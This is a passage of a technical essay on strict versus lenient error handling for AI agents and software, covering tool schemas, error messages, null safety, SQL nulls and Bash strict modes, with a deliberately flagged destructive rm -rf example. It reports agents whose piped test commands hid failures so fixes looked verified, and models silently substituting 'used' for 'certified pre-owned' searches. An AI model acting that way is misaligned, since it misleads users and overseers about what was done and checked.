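The `enum` line is the closed list. The `pattern` line requires digits, a comma and more digits, so a validator would now reject `51-200`. The last setting makes the validator reject any parameter that the schema does not list, such as the misspelled name `employee_range`. JSON Schema allows unlisted parameters by default. Two whole-number fields would be better still, because "51,200" also looks like a single number.

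A strict schema has to be correct, or it will block valid requests. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, looked at 121 test queries that neither of its models could answer with the original schemas. In 50 of them, the description specified a value that the schema did not allow. A music search, for instance, required the year to be a whole number, but its description gave "dontcare" as the value for songs from any year. Leaving the year out would have worked, but that option was not in the description.

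### What a rejection should tell the agent

A rejection is more useful if it specifies what to change. In *SilentProbe*, all 113 rejections by Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values. The 14 rejections by vendors contained only the message "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) measured how much such details help. Two fairly small models played 50 short text adventure games by writing plans of up to four commands. If a command was not possible at that point in the game, a validator rejected the plan and the model could try again, up to four attempts in total.

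| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same details plus allowed commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same details plus allowed commands, in labeled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Almost all of the improvement came from listing the allowed commands, and it made little difference whether the list was in prose or in labeled fields.

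Results for newer models seem to contradict this. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When the mistake was visible in the agent's own call, such as "40 gallons" where the tool takes a number, agents recovered about as often after the message "Operation failed." as after a detailed explanation. The recovery rates differed by no more than four percentage points.

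This may be because a model can work out that "40 gallons" should be 40, but it cannot guess which commands a game allows or what a vendor calls its departments. Listing the legal values in an error message therefore helps most when the agent has no other way to learn them. Some lists, such as the names of a company's current projects, change too often to go in a schema, but the error message can supply them.

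Wording mattered much more when the problem lay outside the call. When a login had expired and the error message contained only that fact, the agents recovered in 82% of trials. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command reduced recovery to 45%, because these agents had no terminal. For GPT-6 Astra, recovery fell from 75% to 6%, even though the agent had a login tool. Naming the login tool in the message brought average recovery to 84%. After a rate limit, the agents recovered in 6% of trials when the message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it also named the call to repeat.

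Tool authors often make mistakes when they suggest a next step in an error message. In the code of 150 popular MCP servers, Xu and Wu found 949 error messages that suggested one, and half of those steps depended on information about the caller that the server could not have. A server does have information about its own tools, so the safest suggestion is a call to one of them.

The agent's runtime can also help by repeating the error in a new message to the model, with a sentence on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

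### The case for lenient handling

The main argument for leniency is compatibility. People update clients and servers at different times, so a new client may send an optional parameter that an older server does not support. If the server ignores it, the client still gets a useful answer, whereas a strict server would reject the request until someone updated the client or the server. Making an existing service strict can also break programs that have been sending a harmless extra parameter for years.

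This argument is good for parameters that do not affect what the answer means. If a service ignores a preferred language for its help texts, the caller still gets the right records. But if it ignores a filter, the caller gets the answer to a different question. A service could therefore ignore unknown parameters that the caller marks as optional and reject all others. It could also let callers choose strict handling and keep the lenient default for old programs. Thomson and Schinazi instead recommend active maintenance, which means revising specifications and software over time to remove the ambiguities that leniency hides.

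Compatibility is less of a concern for agents that read the current schema at the start of each session. The harder case is an agent with outdated documentation. Dip and colleagues tested something close to this by giving seven open models documentation for nine of the research APIs with one filter name wrong. When the services accepted the resulting requests, the models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and the correct one in only 3.5%. When the runtime rejected unknown parameters and returned the list of allowed ones, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose to 70.8%.

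This kind of check misses some errors. Most of the remaining errors came from APIs that take filters inside the search text, such as `human[orgn]`, because a validator treats that text as a single value. Checking parameter names also doesn't catch a bad value in a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, the service ignored the date, and every answer was wrong despite the check. A `pattern` line for the date would catch that mistake, but only if the schema has the right format.

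### Requests that the model weakens itself

No schema check can detect a weakened request, because the call that reaches the tool is valid. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade* and found it with a car-search service whose documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new" but omitted `cpo` (certified pre-owned), which the service also accepted. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 cases and got a plausible list of the wrong vehicles. Li and colleagues' three-call test cannot detect the downgrade either, since `used` is a legal value that changes the results as it should, so someone has to compare the call with what the user asked for.

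Adding `cpo` to a closed list in the schema solved the problem in this case, but even a complete list does not help if the service has no category for what the user wants. The department list that Li and colleagues recovered has no value for engineering. A model that must find engineers using only the listed values may choose `it` or `product`, and the search will then return people who may not be engineers. Failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 because the models stopped sending values that the service silently rejects, but this does not show that they found engineers.

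What the agent tells the user therefore matters. *AgentHabit* (2026), an inventory of agent behavior, distinguishes between an agent that silently changes an impossible request and one that explains the problem and offers an alternative. The description in the repaired schema above includes an instruction to explain, but a model may ignore it. A tool can make the substitution easier to notice by returning the filters it applied, so that a list of cars comes with the words "condition: used".

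## Missing values and null safety

A tool can answer a request correctly and still return a record with missing data. For example, a shop's product list may include a new coffee whose price nobody has entered yet. Most languages represent missing data with a special value called *null* (`None` in Python, `nil` in Lua and Ruby), but they differ in what happens when a program tries to use it.

In Java, null refers to no object, so calling a method on it or using it in arithmetic throws a `NullPointerException`. Python also raises an error when code multiplies `None` by two. JavaScript first converts both sides of a multiplication to numbers, and null becomes 0, so `null * 2` returns 0 without an error.

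*Null safety* is a type rule that requires code to handle a possibly missing value before using it. In Kotlin, the type `Int` always holds a whole number, while the *optional type* `Int?` holds either a whole number or null. If `price` has the type `Int?`, the compiler rejects `price * 2`. It allows the multiplication inside a branch that begins with `if (price != null)`, because `price` must be a number there. Swift, Rust and TypeScript (with the `strictNullChecks` setting) have similar rules, as does Scala's safe mode.

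### One function in three forms

Here are three versions of a Python function that calculates what a customer owes, in cents, for some quantity of an item. `prices.get(item)` returns the item's price, or `None` if there isn't one.

```python
# 1. Unchecked
def line_total(prices: dict[str, int], item: str, quantity: int) -> int:
    return prices.get(item) * quantity

# 2. Checked by type
def line_total(prices: dict[str, int], item: str, quantity: int) -> int:
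    price = prices.get(item)
    if price is None:
        raise ValueError(f"No price for {item}")
    return price * quantity

# 3. "Checked" with a default
def line_total(prices: dict[str, int], item: str, quantity: int) -> int:
    return prices.get(item, 0) * quantity
```

Python ignores the type annotations when it runs the code, but a separate type checker such as mypy enforces them.

| Version | Type checker | Two coffees, no price on file |
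|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Rejects it | Raises a TypeError |
| Checked by type | Accepts it | Stops with "No price for coffee" |
| "Checked" with a default | Accepts it | Returns 0 |

Null safety removes a class of crashes, but it does not guarantee that the code will fail loudly instead. The type rule only requires the code to handle a missing price in some way, so the checker rejects the first version, which fails loudly, and accepts the third, which charges nothing for the coffee.

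Null-safe languages have short operators for the third version. In Kotlin, `price ?: 0` means "the price, or 0 if there is none", and TypeScript's `??` does the same. The *safe call* `?.` skips an operation when the value before it is missing. If an order has no customer, `customer?.sendReceipt()` sends no receipt and reports no error. These operators are often the quickest way to get code past the compiler, much as catching an exception and carrying on is the quickest way to stop a crash.

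Replacing a missing value with a default is sometimes right. A customer without a discount should get a discount of 0, but a product without a price should not cost 0. Both values are optional whole numbers, so a type checker cannot distinguish the two cases, and the programmer or agent has to know what a missing value means in each.

A large outage at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, shows both outcomes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a database change filled a configuration file with duplicate entries and pushed it over a size limit. Cloudflare used the file to score how likely each visitor was to be a bot and was running two versions of the software that read it.

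The newer version was written in Rust, which requires code to handle a possible error before using a result. The code used `unwrap()`, which stops the program if there is an error, so visitors got error pages. The older version showed no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots turned away large numbers of real people.

The loud failure did more damage here. On the older version, customers who did not use the score noticed nothing, and engineers switched two services back to it during the outage because the impact was smaller. A fault in bot scoring should not have stopped all the traffic that passed through the scoring module. The older version's zeros were still wrong, and a customer looking only at the scores had no sign of a fault.

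About two weeks later, the older version caused another outage when its Lua code tried to look up a field in an object that did not exist. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the mistake had gone undetected for years and did not occur in the Rust replacement, and credits strong type systems with preventing such mistakes. The two outages fit the distinction above, since Rust's types prevented the accidental use of a missing object but still let programmers choose a bad response to an error.

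### Missing values that pass without an error

SQL treats null as an unknown value. If a product's price is null, the condition `price < 500` is neither true nor false, and a query returns only the rows for which its condition is true. The product is therefore missing from both a list of products under 500 cents and a list of products at 500 cents or more.

The same logic can empty a whole result. This query is meant to find products that nobody has ordered:

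```sql
SELECT name FROM products
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT product_id FROM orders);
```

If even one order has a null in `product_id`, the query returns no rows. The unknown product could be any product, so the condition is never true. An agent that reads the empty list could report that every product has sold at least once.

SQL leaves nulls out of totals and averages. For prices of 400, 500 and null, the average is 450. If the query first replaces the null with zero, using `COALESCE(price, 0)`, the average is 300. Neither result comes with a warning. The fail-loud alternative is to declare the column `NOT NULL`, so that the database rejects any attempt to add a product without a price.

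Python's data libraries handle missing values differently. In pandas, which many analysts use for tables, sums and averages skip missing values by default, and a column of numbers that are all missing adds up to 0. NumPy, the numerical library that pandas is built on, returns NaN ("not a number") if any value is missing. This kind of difference affected a rule in *RuleFlow* (2026), a system in which language models write faster replacements for pandas code. The rule took a column's minimum with NumPy, so it was correct only for data without missing values.

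JavaScript has a second empty value, `undefined`, for things that were never set. If code misspells `product.price` as `product.prise`, it gets `undefined` rather than an error, and multiplying that by two gives NaN. If the program then sends the result to another program as JSON, the usual text format for exchanging data, JavaScript writes null, because JSON has no NaN. If the receiving program is also in JavaScript and multiplies that null by a number, it gets 0, so the coffee's price is again zero even though nobody wrote a default.

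TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, catches the misspelling if the programmer has declared which fields a product has. But it does not check data that arrives while the program is running. If a web service leaves out a price that the declaration requires, the code still compiles, and the program accepts the incomplete data unless it validates the data on arrival.

### Evidence from human-written software

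The most controlled evidence comes from JavaScript. In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in public projects. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix, added type annotations around the faulty lines, and ran the type checkers Flow (from Facebook) and TypeScript (from Microsoft).

Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. TypeScript 2.0 caught 22 bugs that version 1.8, which had no strict null checks, had missed, an increase of 58%. Null checking therefore accounted for more than a third of TypeScript 2.0's catches and about one in twenty of all the bugs.

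The checkers ran on the same faulty code that developers had committed, so differences between teams or projects cannot explain the result. The figure probably understates the benefit of types in general, since the sample contains only bugs that survived until somebody made them public. On the other hand, Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was when they added the annotations, and ordinary developers would not have known.

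Most of the missed bugs were failures to meet the specification, which a type checker cannot detect. TypeScript also missed three bugs that Flow caught. It allowed code to join a missing value to a string, which can produce text such as "Dear null".

*NullAway* (Banerjee, Clapp and Sridharan, 2019) describes a null checker for Java that Uber ran on every build of its Android apps. The checker treats parameters, return values and stored fields as never null unless a programmer marks them otherwise. To limit false alarms, it also makes some assumptions that can be wrong, for example that a library without such marks never returns null.

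Banerjee and colleagues collected the null crashes from 30 days of use and merged those that had followed the same path through the code. This left 100 distinct crashes:

| Cause | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|
| Library code without null annotations | 64 |
| Programmers overrode the checker | 17 |
| Something changed the code or its data after the check | 17 |
| Other | 2 |

Nearly all the crashes occurred where checked code interacted with something outside the checker's control, and none came from the checker's shortcuts in code it had fully checked. In ten crashes, for instance, a framework that loads stored data had written null into a field that should never hold it. This matters for agents, whose code gets much of its data from tools and web services that a type checker does not cover.

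Banerjee and colleagues could not measure how many crashes the checker prevented, because Uber had been running one null checker or another for more than two years and they had no data from before then. They report only that null errors made up less than 5% of the crashes in Uber's Android apps. The overhead was moderate. Builds took about 15% longer on open-source projects, and Uber's code had roughly 12 annotations per thousand lines.

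Google's figures for Kotlin compare results before and after adoption, but they come from company reports without a published method. Android Developers' *Google Home reduces #1 cause of crashes by 33%* reports that NullPointerExceptions fell by 33% after the team began writing new features in Kotlin. About 30% of the code was in Kotlin by June 2020. The report does not give the number of crashes, the period or the number of users, and the team also adopted a set of new Android libraries.

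Firebase (2021), Google's platform for app developers, reports that Android apps built with Kotlin have 20% fewer crashes. Teams that choose Kotlin may also have newer code or more time for testing, so the language may not explain the whole difference. Google also promotes Kotlin for Android. It is plausible that Kotlin reduces null crashes, since its type rules are designed to prevent them, but I would not rely on the 20% figure.

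Crash counts can also fall when errors become silent. If a team replaces a crash with a default of 0, the count falls even if 0 is the wrong answer. Neither the Kotlin figures nor Uber's data can show how often that happened.

### What type checks do for generated code

Code written by language models often fails to handle missing values. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that missing null checks were a critical gap in generated code. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), an automatic analysis of changes to open-source projects found 159 issues in GPT-4o's code, 160% more than in the human versions of the same changes. The issues included uses of null pointers that could crash the program. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

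A null checker can find such omissions, but somebody still has to fix them. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) warns that patches written by models are often "plausible but incorrect". Such patches remove the checker's error message but break something else. Replacing a missing price with 0 would be an example.

Another approach is to enforce the type rules while the model is still writing. A model produces code in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a program that checks each chosen token before adding it to the code:

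1. The model picks a token.
2. The checker works out whether the code so far, plus that token, could still grow into a program with correct types.
3. If so, the token stays. If not, its probability drops to zero and the model picks again.

In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number but `parseInt` needs text. The model would next have completed the call with the wrong type, but the checker blocked that. The model instead wrote `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

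Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short TypeScript problems. Without the constraint, an average of 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The 94% includes undeclared names and wrong arguments of every kind, so it doesn't measure null errors specifically. It also covers only compile errors, and a program can compile and still be wrong. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) cites studies that attribute 33.6% of failed programs to type errors.

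The constraint removed many compile errors but led to far smaller gains in working programs. These are the results for four of the models when they wrote code from a description, on a set of problems called HumanEval:

| Model | Compile errors, without → with constraint | Programs passing all tests, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 → 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% |
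| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% |

For two of the stronger models, Mündler and colleagues also examined the programs that compiled only because of the constraint. Most of them, 32 of 47 across two sets of problems, passed the tests, but the other 15 failed. Without the constraint, the compiler would have rejected those 15, so where nobody has written tests, the constraint could turn a loud failure into a silent one.

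Mündler and colleagues describe a model that wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing if its loop found no answer. TypeScript's rules require the function to return a number in every case, so the constraint made the model add another statement, and it wrote `return 1`. They consider this a correct fallback, but the type rule would also have accepted `return 0` or `return 7`.

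### Typed and untyped languages compared

In *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), GitHub argues that types help AI fit new code into existing projects without breaking assumptions. It cites the rapid growth of several typed languages on its platform, which is evidence that they are popular but not that they reduce errors.

In March 2026, Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, compared languages directly by having Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a simplified version of the version-control program Git. The agent first built four commands and then added four more, with 20 repetitions in each of 15 set-ups. Three pairs of set-ups show what types cost:

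| Set-up | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 75 seconds | $0.38 |
| Python with the mypy checker | 125 seconds | $0.57 |
| Ruby | 73 seconds | $0.36 |
| Ruby with the Steep checker | 187 seconds | $0.84 |
| JavaScript | 81 seconds | $0.39 |
| TypeScript | 133 seconds | $0.62 |

Endoh reports that every run in these six set-ups passed its tests, so the experiment measured the overhead of types but had little chance of showing a benefit. The agent also had the tests while it worked and could keep correcting the code until they passed. Endoh accepts that untested parts of the untyped programs may contain type errors, and that types may be worthwhile in larger projects. Endoh helps develop Ruby and mentions this as a possible bias.

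Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied a much larger set of programs written by seven models for contest-style problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They analyzed 86,726 programs that did not compile or failed with an error while running. Rust, which has the strictest compiler of the four, accounted for 23,416 of the 52,669 compile failures. It also had the most programs with runtime errors, 11,038 compared with 5,605 for C++.

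Some of Rust's extra runtime errors may be faults that would have passed silently in C, so they don't necessarily mean that the Rust programs were worse. For example, Rust stops a program that reads past the end of a list, whereas C may carry on with whatever is in memory there. The study can't settle this because Nogueira and colleagues deliberately left out programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. They explain that an error message is easy to classify, whereas a wrong answer requires a judgment about what the program was supposed to do.

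### Wrong answers from data with gaps

None of these experiments measures how often null-safe code gives a wrong answer where unchecked code would have crashed. Mündler and colleagues ran tests, which catch wrong answers, but did not separate wrong answers from crashes. A direct comparison would have agents write the same programs for data with missing values, with and without a null checker, and sort the results into correct answers, reported errors and wrong answers presented as correct.

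Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured wrong answers in their benchmark *RADAR*, but did not compare programming languages. They gave models 53 questions about real tables, such as what the average taxi fare per mile was. They damaged up to 10% of the rows, for example by deleting values, so that a calculation that ignored the damage would go wrong. The models could run Python code and were told to watch for missing data and four other kinds of fault.

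| Model, with Python | Correct on clean tables | Correct with missing values |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% |

o4-mini answered every question correctly when the tables were complete and only about half of them when values were missing. The score does not separate wrong numbers from code that crashed, so it is an upper limit on silent errors rather than a count of them. These are also models from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

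Missing values are difficult to handle partly because the right response varies. The model sometimes had to drop the incomplete row and sometimes could work out the missing value from other columns, such as body mass index from height and weight. Across the different types of damage, o4-mini was right in 67.6% of cases where it had to drop rows but only 44.8% of those where it had to derive or replace a value. Gu and colleagues observed that models with access to code often applied a generic routine, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without identifying what was wrong.

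A runtime can make such gaps easier to notice by checking the data between steps. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three files. The files had no header row, so pandas used the first row of data as column names. The agent's code then joined the files into a table 260 times too long without raising an exception.

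A monitor with fixed rules caught the fault in a trial run on 100 rows. One rule limited table growth in a single step to a factor of five. Another tracked the share of missing values, which had jumped by 45 percentage points in the join column. The agent's next attempt passed. The developers chose this case to demonstrate their system, so it is not evidence of how many faults such rules would miss. The monitor needed no extra calls to a language model and could run after every step.

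## Strict execution modes in shells, databases and scripts

In Python, a missing price stops the program unless somebody has written a default. A shell does the opposite and carries on unless somebody has told it to stop. Agents do much of their work through a shell, usually Bash on Linux, so its defaults determine which mistakes they hear about:

- When a command fails, Bash runs the next one. A script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so a script that ends with `echo done` reports success whatever happened earlier.
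- When a variable has no value, Bash puts an empty string in its place and gives no warning.
- A *pipeline* such as `sort names.txt | tail` feeds the output of one command into the next. It returns the exit code of the last command, so a failure in an earlier one disappears.

GNU's *The Set Builtin*, part of the Bash manual, describes three stricter settings. `set -e` ends the script when a command fails, with some exceptions. `set -u` makes it an error to use an unset variable. `set -o pipefail` makes a pipeline return a failure code if any command in it fails. Many scripts begin with all three, written as `set -euo pipefail`.

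### Deleting the wrong folder

This script reads the name of a folder from a file and deletes what is in the folder. Nobody should run it.

```bash
#!/bin/bash
build_dir=$(cat path.txt)
rm -rf "$build_dir/"*
echo "Clean-up finished"
```

`$( )` runs a command and inserts its output, and `rm -rf` deletes files and folders without a confirmation prompt. If `path.txt` does not exist, `cat` fails, `build_dir` ends up empty, and the third line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete. GNU's `rm` has a safeguard against deleting `/` itself, but it does not apply here because Bash replaces `/*` with the names of all the top-level folders before `rm` starts. The script then prints "Clean-up finished" and returns 0.

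Whether a strict setting prevents this depends on why the variable is empty. The last column shows what happens if line 3 uses `${build_dir:?}`, which raises an error when the value is missing or empty.

| Why the variable is empty | `set -e` | `set -u` | `set -e` with `pipefail` | `:?` in line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `path.txt` does not exist | Stops | Deletes | Stops | Stops |
| The same, but line 2 also pipes the text through `tail` | Deletes | Deletes | Stops | Stops |
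| Line 3 misspells the name as `biuld_dir` | Deletes | Stops | Deletes | Stops |
| `path.txt` exists but is empty | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Stops |

`set -u` catches the misspelling but not the missing file, because line 2 leaves the variable empty rather than unset. `pipefail` only changes the pipeline's exit code, so `set -e` or the caller has to stop the script. None of the settings catches the empty file, because every command before the deletion succeeds.

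### The Steam bug of 2015

Something very similar happened to users of Steam, Valve's game platform. According to the original bug report of 14 January 2015, quoted in Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*, a Linux user had moved Steam's folder to another drive and restarted the program after a crash. Steam reinstalled itself and deleted every file the user owned, including those on a 3-terabyte backup drive. TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive* reports that Valve said the bug had affected a "handful of users" and that it could not reproduce the problem.

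Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace the deletion to two lines that stood more than 300 lines apart:

```bash
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. It takes the path used to start the script, cuts off the file name, enters the remaining folder and prints its full path. If somebody starts the script by its file name alone, the path contains no folder, so the line cuts nothing off. `cd` then tries to enter a folder with the script's name and fails, which leaves `STEAMROOT` empty.

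By the rules above, `set -u` would not have raised an error for `STEAMROOT`, but `set -e` should have stopped the script at the first line. However, Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) reports that a different, unset variable seems to have triggered the function that deleted the files. If so, `set -u` might have accidentally prevented the loss by stopping the script at that variable.

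ShellCheck, a widely used checker for shell scripts, now recommends `${STEAMROOT:?}` for this line. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also shows how easily a handwritten check can go wrong. The paper's safe version deletes files if the folder is not (`!=`) the root of the disk. Without the exclamation mark, the script deletes files only if the folder is the root, and no strict setting catches the error.

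### Failing tests that report success

Test runs can print thousands of lines, so agents often pipe the output into `tail`, which keeps only the last few. The shell then reports the exit code of `tail` instead of that of the test run. In the example, `pytest` runs a project's Python tests, and `$?` holds the exit code of the previous command.

```bash
pytest tests/ | tail -n 5
echo $?      # 0, even if tests failed

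set -o pipefail
pytest tests/ | tail -n 5
echo $?      # 1 if tests failed
```

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), the agents' instructions contained a test command with an outdated path, so `pytest` found no tests and exited with an error. The agents had piped the output into `tail` or `head`, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 such runs with Claude Sonnet, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. In 16 of 38 runs, the smaller Haiku also discarded the error messages by adding `2>/dev/null`. `pipefail` would preserve `pytest`'s exit code even then, but the agent still wouldn't see what had gone wrong.

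The outdated instructions did not affect whether the agents fixed the bug. But they harm anyone who relies on the check, because a log that counts every test command as a verification would list these fixes as verified.

Runtimes differ in what they do with an exit code. Under the strict rule in *Bash tool runtime*, the documentation of an open-source coding agent, a missing or non-zero exit code becomes a tool error and zero becomes a success, so a failed test run piped into `tail` would count as a success. Another version mentions an optional fix-up that keeps pipes at the end of a command from hiding output before the runtime can capture it. If the fix-up removes the pipe, it would also restore the correct exit code. The agent OpenClaw is more lenient. In *test(agents): cover exec non-zero exits*, a command that exits with code 1 has the status "completed", and the agent learns of the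 failure from a line of text.

Shells tolerate non-zero exit codes by default because some commands return them for ordinary results. `grep`, which searches text, returns 1 when it finds no match, and `diff` returns 1 when two files differ. A runtime that turns every non-zero code into an error reports these results as failures.

Human developers lose exit codes in pipes too. The developers of Bazel, a tool for building and testing software, had to add `pipefail` after they piped test output into another command and found that the pipe had lost the exit code. On Bitbucket Pipelines, a service that builds and tests code automatically, a step passes if an early command in a pipe fails but the last one succeeds, as Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* explains. Cylc, which runs scientific workflows, has a safer default, described in its *Known Issues*, of turning on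 `pipefail` for every Bash job.

An agent runtime could do the same, though it would raise some false alarms. Bitcoin's main software project had a test script that silently ignored some failures because it lacked `pipefail`. When maflcko proposed turning it on (*ci*, 2026), two tasks that had been passing broke. In one, `grep` returned a failure because it found no matches. The other used `head -1`, which quits after one line, and a command still writing to it then usually fails. According to BashFAQ's *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?*, whether this happens depends on how much the command writes, so the same script can pass one day and fail the next. `tail` avoids this problem because it reads to the end.

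CLI Agent Spec's *pipeline exit masking* proposes that tools include an `ok` field in their output as well as returning an exit code, and that agents check this field before piping the data anywhere. This helps only if the tool adopts the convention and the agent checks the field.

### Web errors that count as success

Strict settings rely on programs to report failure, but `curl`, the usual command for fetching data from the web, often doesn't. If the server responds with status 404 or 500, `curl` still returns 0 because it completed the transfer.

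```bash
set -euo pipefail
curl "$url" > prices.csv
echo "Prices updated"
```

If the price list has moved, this script saves the server's error page as `prices.csv` and prints "Prices updated". With the option `--fail`, `curl` returns code 22 for HTTP statuses of 400 and above, and `set -e` then ends the script. Neither `--fail` nor `set -e` catches an error message sent with status 200.

### Gaps in `set -e`

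Some commands return a non-zero code as part of their job. In `if [ -d /backup ]`, the code answers the question of whether a folder exists, and the script should not stop when the answer is no. Bash therefore ignores `set -e` inside conditions. It also ignores the setting for everything that runs inside a function called from a condition, which is harder to foresee:

```bash
set -e
save() {
  cp report.txt /backup/     # fails: the disk is full
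  echo "Saved"
}

if save; then
  echo "Backup complete"
fi
```

This prints "Saved" and "Backup complete". If the script called `save` on a line of its own, it would stop at `cp`. Writing `save || exit 1` also prevents that stop, so an attempt to handle the error can keep it from being detected. In an example from smoser (2023), a script tried to create two disk volumes. Both attempts failed with "out of space", but the script reported that it had created each volume, printed "Success" and returned 0.

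Bash also turns `set -e` off inside command substitutions, written `$( )`, unless the script sets `inherit_errexit`, an option added in version 4.4. Without that option, if the first of several commands in the substitution fails and the last succeeds, the script continues.

A plain assignment such as `build_dir=$(cat path.txt)` returns the exit code of `cat`, so `set -e` stops the script if `cat` fails. Inside a function, programmers often write `local build_dir=$(cat path.txt)` to keep the variable private to that function. Bash then returns the exit code of `local`, which succeeds even when `cat` fails. Moving the deletion script into a function this way would remove the protection that `set -e` gave it.

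`set -e` also stops correct scripts. In an example from BashFAQ, the command `let i++` increases a counter from zero but returns a failure code, because the value before the increase was zero. The script ends there, and because `set -e` prints no error message of its own, an agent gets only a non-zero exit code. Adding the line `trap 'echo "Line $LINENO failed" >&2' ERR` prints a message in many cases, though the trap has the same exceptions as `set -e`.

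Critics argue that the gaps make the setting worse than useless, because people trust it. Jane Street's *when bash scripts bite* criticizes guides that persuade readers to paste `set -euo pipefail` into their scripts blindly, and describes a production script that failed silently. On a Bash mailing list, Wooledge (2013, *Re*) called `set -e` "useless rubbish that should be avoided". Of the three contributors who give a recommendation in BashFAQ, two want programmers to write their own checks instead, and the third would keep the setting and learn its pitfalls.

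As critics point out, `set -e` cannot replace a check before a dangerous command, but handwritten checks work only where somebody has written them. In *Bash in the Wild*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2022) ran ShellCheck on 1.35 million scripts from GitHub and found that 21.5% used `cd` to change folder without handling failure. If `cd` fails and the next line is `rm -rf *`, the script deletes the contents of the folder it was already in.

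An agent usually needs only one more call to recover from a false stop, so it makes sense to turn on strict modes by default and add explicit checks where a mistake would do serious damage.

### PowerShell, MySQL and JavaScript

Other systems have similar settings, but the word "strict" covers different things in each.

| Setting | Turns into an error | Leaves silent |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell: `$ErrorActionPreference = 'Stop'` | Problems after which PowerShell's own commands would print a message and continue | By itself, a failure code from a separate program such as `git` |
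| PowerShell: `Set-StrictMode -Version Latest` | Using a variable that nobody has set | A variable that holds an empty string |
| MySQL: strict SQL mode | Storing a value that does not fit its column | A `DELETE` with no condition, which empties the table |
| MySQL: `--safe-updates` | An `UPDATE` or `DELETE` with neither a limit nor a condition on an indexed column | `DELETE FROM orders LIMIT 1000000` |
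| JavaScript: `"use strict"` | Assigning to an undeclared variable or a read-only property | Reading a misspelled property, or multiplying null by two |

PowerShell's default is louder than Bash's because it prints errors from its own commands in red, but the script still continues. If `Copy-Item` cannot copy a file to the backup drive and the next line is `Remove-Item`, PowerShell prints an error and then deletes the original. The `Stop` setting prevents the deletion. To stop on failure codes from separate programs, a script also needs `$PSNativeCommandUseErrorActionPreference`, which is available in newer versions.

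Without strict mode, MySQL replaces invalid values with valid ones. A `TINYINT` column holds whole numbers up to 127, and if a program stores 300 in it, MySQL saves 127. If a program adds a product without a price, and the price column is required but has no default, MySQL saves 0. In both cases it records a warning, which the program has to check for explicitly. Strict mode rejects both writes and has been the default since version 5.7, but administrators can switch it off to keep old applications working.

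The `--safe-updates` option belongs to MySQL's command-line client, so an agent that reaches the database through a Python library doesn't get it automatically. The option makes mistaken deletions easier to notice, but it can also cause silent errors when reading data. Unless a query sets its own limit, the client returns at most 1,000 rows. A user who knows the option may expect that, but an agent that counts the rows it receives could report that a shop with 40,000 customers has 1,000.

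JavaScript's strict mode mostly concerns assignments. It makes a misspelled line such as `totl = 5` stop the program instead of creating a new global variable named `totl` and leaving `total` unchanged. Modern JavaScript modules are always strict, so newly written code often has this protection.

### What studies of shell bugs can show

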